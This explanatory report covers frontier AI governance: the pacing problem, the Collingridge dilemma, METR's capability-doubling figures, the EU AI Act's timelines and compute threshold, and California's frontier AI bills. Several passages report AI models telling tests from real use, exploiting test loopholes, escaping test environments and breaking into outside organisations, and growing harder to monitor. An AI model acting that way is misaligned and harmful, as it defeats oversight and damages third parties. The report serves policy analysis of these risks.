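# Governing frontier AI to 2050: institutions, and the gap between fast development and slow regulation

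## Why rules for frontier AI come later than the models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models handle many kinds of task, from writing text and code to answering scientific questions, whereas older AI systems each did one job. The governance of frontier AI consists of the laws, voluntary agreements, agencies and proposed treaties through which governments, and sometimes developers, try to limit the harm these models might do. This is persistently difficult because developers release stronger models every few months, while most laws and international institutions take years to create.

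A few companies build frontier AI models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Google is the third large American developer, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make competing models.

Because the frontier moves, a law needs a fixed test for which models it covers. Lawmakers have often used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. During training, computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training text well. Each arithmetic operation in this process is one FLOP, and the total measures the size of the training run. Engineers estimate that total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, so a model with 100 billion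 parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer can therefore work out before training starts whether the rule will apply, but training computation becomes a less accurate measure of a model's ability as engineers find other ways to improve models.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, sorts the risks a regulator might want to prevent into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control. Systemic risks develop more slowly and include damage to employment and to people's capacity to decide for themselves. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could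 not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was the companies' own decision, and most such risk management is still voluntary.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The standard statement of the problem is a book from Arizona State University, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his own chapter, "The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law", the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technologies are speeding up while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often in gridlock, agencies find it ever harder to write or change rules, and courts are slow. As a result, Marchant argued, some problems fall under frameworks that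 no longer fit them, and others fall under no meaningful oversight at all.

One of his examples shows that the pacing problem comes partly from poor drafting, in which legislators assume that the facts will not change, rather than from surprising inventions. The US Congress tied the duty to clean up polluted air to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. The problem was foreseeable from the text of the statute.

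The Collingridge dilemma is older and concerns knowledge more than speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs the argument step by step. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know what those effects will be while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but do not know enough to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design or use, but nobody could have foreseen smog or lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but too much else depended on the car as it was.

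Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend on it without some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be. He also doubts that ignorance is ever as complete as the dilemma requires. A planner in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Frontier AI seems to lie somewhere between these two cases. Testers can measure some dangerous abilities before release, but they cannot foresee everything that millions of users will do with a model.

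The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma overlap, and writers often treat them as one, but they call for different remedies. Passing laws faster would help with the pacing problem, but legislators would still have to decide what to put in the laws. Bengio and colleagues describe a very similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

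### Where the delay comes from

Evidence about a model's dangers comes late and may be getting harder to obtain. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability that is discovered only after release.

Fixed procedures also slow down legislatures and standards bodies. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, took four to five years to produce their standard for managing AI risk. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, called that far too long, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. Tekla Emborg points out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act did not define general-purpose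 AI and covered only systems built for specific purposes. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, and negotiators were still fighting over how to fit general-purpose models into the text in the last weeks of 2023.

AI companies hold much of the expertise and nearly all of the inside information. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had far more access than outsiders usually get when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable worry. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a legislator who wanted to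 check them could not see most of the evidence behind them.

Companies also lobby, and Emborg describes them pressing to keep foundation models, the large models on which other products run, out of the AI Act altogether and encouraging the idea that slowing the technology is impossible or unwise. They do not always ask for less regulation, however. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports the US vice-president's description of AI companies as pleading for it. A company can sincerely want a law and still spend months disputing whether it should cover the company's own models.

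Finally, governments fear losing an AI race. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) write in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that American politics treats AI as a winner-takes-all contest for economic and geopolitical supremacy, in which urging caution can sound unpatriotic. According to Kornbluh (2026) in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, President Trump said on a visit to China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

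These causes need different remedies. Shorter procedures would help a standards committee but would not solve the problem of redacted evidence, and a government afraid of falling behind may not want a faster procedure.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every d months and that a rule takes T months to come into force. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in that time. If d = 7, a rule that takes 14 months applies to models four times as capable as those its drafters knew. If the rule takes 63 months, capability doubles nine times, which is a factor of 512.

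The seven-month figure comes from METR, which published it in March 2025 for a measure called the time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve to an AI model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of about 320 minutes, roughly ninety times as long.

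Growth has since been faster than one doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which re-estimates the rate on a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table shows the recalculated figures, including a row for a rule that takes four years, the shorter estimate for the ISO/IEC standard.

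| Time the rule takes | Doubling every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 4 | about 10 | about 28 |
| 48 months | about 116 | about 2,300 | about 90,000 |
| 63 months | 512 | about 26,000 | over 3 million |

Growth over long delays is enormous but nearly impossible to estimate, so the bottom row deserves some suspicion. METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days. For a 14-month rule, that range gives a usable growth factor of between 6 and 16. For a 63-month rule, it gives a factor of between just under 4,000 and about 250,000, and even that assumes the trend will last five years.

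The formula is more useful when rearranged to show how long drafters have. If they can tolerate growth by a factor of k before their rule starts to fail, they have d × log2(k) months, where d is the doubling time in months. For a factor of four, they had 14 months at the old doubling time. They have less than nine months if the doubling time is 131 days, and less than six if it is 89 days.

Halving d squares the growth factor, so 4 becomes 16 and 512 becomes 262,144. There is some evidence that the pace has increased. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR studied Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR used a different index of capability, so the result does not apply directly to time horizons.

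METR's time horizon trend has held up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Measurement has also become harder at the longest horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on the January task set, and METR had timed people on only 5 of that set's 31 longest tasks.

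A larger worry is that METR's tasks differ from most work in an office or a laboratory. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and a computer can score most of them. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff did not judge a single AI-designed evaluation useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In Epoch AI's office trial, none of the six models met the standard the group expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that at 80% success the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times too long. It also finds that OpenAI's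 internal horizon is growing far more slowly than the trend predicts. If Naam is right, the d that matters for ordinary work is longer than METR's, and the numbers in the table are too high.

The time horizon also doesn't measure danger. A model with four times the horizon of another may be less likely to help someone make a weapon if its developer has improved the safeguards. Some rules also go out of date faster than others. A list of specific tests that a model must pass can be out of date before it takes effect, while a duty to report serious accidents works about as well for a strong model as for a weak one.

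### The case for waiting

The same arithmetic can serve as an argument against early rules. If a law will apply to models hundreds of times more capable than those its drafters knew, perhaps they should not write it yet. Carvão and colleagues argue more generally that detailed mandates risk fixing early assumptions in law and so limiting experiment and learning. The European proposal of 2021 is a good example, since its drafters aimed at single-purpose systems just before general-purpose ones became dominant. Emborg draws the opposite lesson from the same case. She wants the Commission to have wider powers to amend the Act without a full legislative procedure, and a strong central office to enforce it. The disagreement is partly over whether officials can easily correct a bad early rule, since anyone who thinks they can will see little harm in starting with an imperfect one.

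Early rules may also protect companies that are already large. Compliance costs burden small firms more than big ones, and big firms have the staff and the motive to shape the rules, which is how regulatory capture begins. Early rules also harm the public if they delay useful products in medicine, science or education. People who favour regulatory restraint point to the internet of the 1990s, which American policy largely shielded from regulation and which then produced an enormous new economy. Their opponents point to social media, and blame the same lack of rules for damage to mental health and democracy. Neither precedent settles much, because the two sides are citing different results of the same policy.

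The most practical argument for waiting is that existing law already applies to AI. A person injured by an AI product can sue, contracts still bind, and fraud committed with a chatbot is still illegal. On this view, courts and agencies could handle familiar disputes as they arise, and look closely at a new technology only when someone offers it to the public. Andrew Askland sets out this position in his introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, but argues that officials who start late have more to learn at once and may delay a good product while they catch up. By then, he adds, the technology may also have become "locked in", so bound up with other systems that a better design can no longer replace it. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and it undercuts the assumption that governments can always act later.

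In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by governing new technologies with laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare this to technical debt, which programmers take on when they ship quick fixes that make every later change harder. The country never settled the problems of data brokers, cloud computing or app stores, and AI now depends on all three. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to set up a new expert agency. Their argument counts against relying on old law permanently, but it is weaker against a short wait, because a hasty new statute can also be a quick fix.

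The strongest argument against waiting is that some harms cannot be reversed. Lawsuits work when a court can put a price on the damage and the defendant can pay, but neither would be true of a pandemic that someone engineered with a model's help. A developer that has published a model's weights (its trained parameters) cannot recall the copies. Waiting is a form of trial and error, which Collingridge himself considered safe only when mistakes are easy to undo. Governments accepted a version of this reasoning for environmental damage in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

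This reply justifies early rules for a short list of harms, mainly weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It is a much weaker argument for early rules on uses such as customer service chatbots, where a government can watch what happens and then legislate. Croy's objection also applies here. Whether precaution is worthwhile depends on how likely the disaster is, and somebody has to estimate that from poor evidence. A person who puts the chance near zero can accept the whole argument and still prefer to wait.

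### Five questions for any arrangement

Emborg sees two ways to narrow the gap, speeding up oversight and slowing down the technology, and thinks governments can do both. Some governments and companies have tried the first, and campaigners have proposed several forms of the second. Asking the same five questions about each arrangement shows how it would work.

1. What is its lead time, from the first formal proposal to the first enforceable duty? This is the T of the formula. A voluntary scheme may begin within weeks and never reach an enforceable duty at all.
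2. What brings a model under it? The trigger may be a compute threshold, a measured ability, the size of the company or an official's decision. Developers can predict some triggers easily, and those may be the ones that go out of date soonest.
3. Who checks, and with what access? A regulator may have only the developer's own report, or it may have the model itself and the records of its training. Permission to look is also different from permission to publish, as METR found at Anthropic.
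4. How do officials revise it? If every change needs a new statute, the whole delay starts again. Some rules provide for planned adaptation, a duty to gather evidence and revise the rule at set times.
5. Who can stop a dangerous model, and at what point? An order to halt training, a refusal to allow release and a demand for withdrawal are different powers, and the last is worth little once the weights are public.

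## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and it applies directly in every member state. It also affects companies elsewhere. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) points out that American companies must follow it to operate in the EU market.

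Part of the Act governs high-risk AI systems, which are finished products with a sensitive purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants or the AI in a medical device. A separate part governs general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. A chatbot counts as a system, distinct from the model it runs on. Legislators wrote the two sets of rules at different times, and the rules now have very different starting dates.

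### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to add duties for "foundation models". Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a final version that December. The two institutions adopted the Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

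Very few duties began on that day. Bans on certain harmful practices started on 2 February 2025, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025. The Commission had no power to enforce the model duties until 2 August 2026.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed the regulation on 19 November 2025 and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices.

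The lead times below are in whole months.

| Rules | Count starts | Count ends | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model duties, not yet enforceable | June 2023 | August 2025 | about 26 months |
| Model duties, enforceable | June 2023 | August 2026 | about 38 months |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, original date | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, new date | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months |
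| High-risk AI in products, original date | April 2021 | August 2027 | 75 months |
| High-risk AI in products, new date | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 months |

The 38-month figure for the model rules somewhat understates how long such rules take, because Parliament added them to a bill that was already two years old. A separate law would have had to start from nothing. Counting from the bill's proposal in April 2021, the EU took 63 months to gain the power to penalise anyone over a frontier model. Even in 38 months, METR's time horizon would double nearly nine times at the 131-day rate.

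The Omnibus also contains a much faster rule, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it was not in the Commission's text, and Parliament introduced it during the negotiations. It will therefore have gone from proposal to application in less than 13 months. EU institutions can legislate quickly when the rule is narrow, the harm is already visible and few people will defend the product, but rules on frontier models rarely meet all three conditions.

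### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The official reason for the postponement is that companies had no settled way to show that they complied. EU product law usually relies on harmonised standards. Legislators set a general requirement, European standards bodies write the technical details, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirement. The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies had not finished them as the deadline approached. The Omnibus's preamble also attributes the postponement to member states setting up their authorities late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a briefing from the European Parliament's think tank on these delays. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point, which they were due to do by August 2025.

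One reading of this record is that the law was premature. At the four-to-five-year pace of the ISO/IEC standard, a European standard requested in May 2023 would arrive between May 2027 and May 2028, so it was never likely to be ready by August 2026. People who think early regulation does more harm than delay can fairly add that companies spent money preparing for requirements that were still being defined. The preamble itself refers to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected."

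But if the standards were late, the Act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" to replace them. The preamble lists those specifications and the Commission's guidance among the things that were delayed, so the Commission was partly responsible for the failure. The model rules had no harmonised standards either, but they started on time because a Code of Practice, which experts drafted in less than a year, served the same purpose. This suggests that the weakness of the high-risk rules was that they had a fixed starting date but depended on committees the legislators could not hurry.

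The other reading is that lobbying weakened a workable law. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay four months later. The timing suggests that lobbying played a part, but it is weak evidence because the standards were also falling behind schedule during those months. Cooley reports that member states, like industry, had raised concerns about the pace of implementation.

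Missing standards would justify little more than a later date, but the Omnibus also made changes that do not follow from the lack of standards. It took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules and left it to machinery law. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether many products count as high-risk. Employers used to have to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support such knowledge.

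The delay also has a permanent effect. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. The Act always had such a clause, but moving the date by 16 months extends the exemption to high-risk systems launched in those months. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin soon after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those the only dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready early in 2027.

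However, legislators turned down some changes that businesses would have liked. Cooley notes that they rejected a proposal to let companies skip registration when they judge their own system not to be high-risk. They also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. The companies' letter had also asked for a pause in the rules for AI models, but the Omnibus left those on schedule.

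The date for the high-risk rules probably moved because standards were missing, and lobbying probably explains some of the changes to those rules that came with the delay. For frontier AI, it matters more that the rules for AI models stayed in place despite a year of pressure to simplify.

### The duties on the most capable models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models "with systemic risk". These are models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed the most advanced models. A developer could hardly apply that test before training, so the law also sets a compute threshold. *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its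 training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The previous section's example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, falls below this threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The European Commission has estimated that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros, and says that only a handful of companies develop such models.

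The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of some special characteristic, though the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria in an annex to the Act that include the quality of the training data and the number of users. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

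Article 55 gives developers of these models four main duties. The compliance guide *GPAI models* quotes the first three. Developers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

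Article 55 leaves open how much testing is enough and what counts as an acceptable risk. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of this. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter asks developers to set out in advance how they will judge and limit four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. Eight days after the Code was published, the Commission adopted guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

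Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that refuses has the same legal duties and must show that it meets them in another way. Because Article 55 is so general, the model rules should remain fairly useful as the technology changes. But this generality also means that much depends on what developers choose to write about themselves, and on whether the AI Office has the staff to challenge it.

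### How the compute threshold erodes

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is the part of the model rules most exposed to technical change. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through better training data, model designs and training methods. If algorithms become r times more efficient each year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP at the start needs 10^25 / r^t after t years. With r = 3, it needs about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two.

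Two years is also the time between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement. On this assumption, a developer in August 2026 could use a ninth of the computation to match a model exactly at the threshold in August 2024, for example by training a model with 30 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens. If hardware prices had stayed the same, the cost would have fallen from tens of millions of euros to a few million. Many more organisations could afford that than the handful the Commission had in mind, and none of their models would fall under the Act's presumption of systemic risk.

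The result depends heavily on r. The two-year figure is 2.5 × 10^24 if efficiency doubles each year and 4 × 10^23 if it rises fivefold each year. Progress may also be uneven, so a small new model could match an older large one at mathematics but do much worse on factual questions.

Computation done while people use a model widens the gap. A model can often solve a harder problem if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning or makes many attempts and picks the best. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so the 30-billion-parameter model uses about 6 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about 6 × 10^15, a hundred times as much but still less than a hundred-millionth of its training computation. The Act's threshold counts computation done before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data,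 but none done afterwards.

Suppose further, for illustration, that using a hundred times more computation to produce an answer helps as much as ten times more training. The training needed after two years then drops from 1.1 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a ninetieth of the threshold. Longer reasoning helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming, and helps little where the model lacks a fact it needs. The user often decides how long a model works on a problem, so a developer could not report a single figure for total computation in advance, even if the law required one.

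These calculations seem to support lowering the threshold, but there is also a case for raising it. As hardware gets cheaper and developers train larger models, more models pass 10^25 without being near the frontier. Officials should lower the threshold if they are worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, that models can pose with less and less compute, and raise it if they want to supervise only the few most advanced models. Article 51 lists both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to change the number, without specifying a direction. The Commission has added that the set of covered models may change as society adapts to more advanced ones, which could favour a higher number. A lower threshold would impose adversarial testing and incident reporting on smaller companies, which can least afford them.

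The largest models still fall under the rules for systemic risk, since their developers use far more than 10^25 FLOP to train them. The law designates models above that threshold automatically. The gap is below it, where the Commission has to notice a capable small model, gather evidence about it and decide to designate it.

### What the Commission can change by itself

The Act allows the Commission to update some provisions by delegated act, a measure that changes secondary parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. These provisions include:

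- the 10^25 threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators that go with it
- the criteria for designating models below the threshold
- the documentation that developers must keep
- the list of uses that count as high-risk

A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically, after a report from the Commission.

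If efficiency triples each year, the computation needed to match what 10^25 FLOP achieves at the start of a three-month veto period falls only to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of it, and to about 5.8 × 10^24 after six months. The procedure could therefore keep pace with efficiency gains, at least if the Commission started it regularly. The threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 is still 10^25 FLOP. The Commission already has the power to change it, so any delay comes from deciding what the new number should be.

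Other changes need new legislation, including changes to the Article 55 duties themselves, the list of banned practices, the maximum fines, the AI Office's powers over models, the research exemption and the starting dates. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is fast for an EU regulation. Even so, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an agreement expected in late April 2026 slipped because negotiators could not settle how to treat products already covered by EU safety law. The August deadline put pressure on them to reach a deal, and most future amendments will have no such deadline.

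The Act provides for some adaptation. For example, the Commission must keep the list of banned practices under review, and the ban on sexual imagery shows that the list can grow. But the Commission is not required to revise the list, and if it finds a gap, it still has to persuade Parliament and the Council to close it.

The Code of Practice is easier to rewrite, and the Omnibus made it easier still. Previously the Commission could approve a code through a formal implementing act. Now it assesses whether the code is adequate, taking account of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives, and publishes the result. The preamble justifies this on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption of compliance. The Act's most flexible layer is therefore its least binding, whereas the adjustment procedure in the Montreal Protocol,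 the treaty on the ozone layer, allows quick, binding changes.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

高 lists four powers that the AI Office can use against the developer of a general-purpose model. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate the model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Corrective measures can include restricting a model's availability in the EU or taking it off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

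Stan adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act does not create a licensing system, however, so a developer need not wait for approval and can sell a model until the AI Office finds a problem and acts on it. An order to withdraw a model works well if users can reach it only through the developer's servers, but is much less effective once the weights are public.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems, as distinct from models. The office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a developer's own chatbot. In these cases its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. The office may close an investigation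 by making a company's promises legally binding, and reopen it if the company breaks them.

The staff is small for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources" but sets no number. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders arguing that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The letter, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results for itself.

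Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Office gained its powers. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes supervision before the requests as very cooperative.

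Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the requests in more detail, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than thirty companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request receives another, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

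The first harder cases came from incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier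 models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. These could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The AI Office was therefore preparing its first formal cases over these incidents about four months after gaining its powers. That is fairly quick for a new regulator with a small staff, but developers can release several new models in that time.

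It is also unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during testing. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. Their objection has merit, because legislators wanted companies to be able to experiment before selling anything, and a broad reading could bring ordinary laboratory work under EU supervision.

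The Commission could respond that the incidents count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a possibility raised by Bloomberg's sources. Article 55 partly supports this reading because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model that was already on the market, and Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models involved as the company's flagship. Even so, a court might not let the Commission apply duties that attach to models on the market to events inside a laboratory.

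Whether the exemption protects internal testing matters more than any fine, because a model that can break out of a test environment is dangerous before anyone sells it. If the exemption does apply, the AI Office can restrict such a model only once it reaches the EU market, and the EU would need new legislation to intervene sooner.

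## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and all three draw substantially on a California bill that the governor vetoed.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. That compute threshold is ten times the EU's. A trillion-parameter model would reach 10^26 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

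The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut down that model and every copy they controlled. They would also have had to write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether they were following it, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state's attorney general could have sought an injunction. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat violations.

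Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might well be justified. He objected that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", while the largest models would face strict rules even for basic uses. He also wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology.

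The point about small models is sound, since the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. The point about pace is weaker, because SB 1047 required a state agency to reset the compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The law Newsom signed a year later leaves such changes to the legislature.

### What SB 53 dropped and kept

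After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, who published it in June 2025. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). California took just under 23 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047, its failed first attempt, to an enforceable duty, compared with about 38 months for the EU's model rules.

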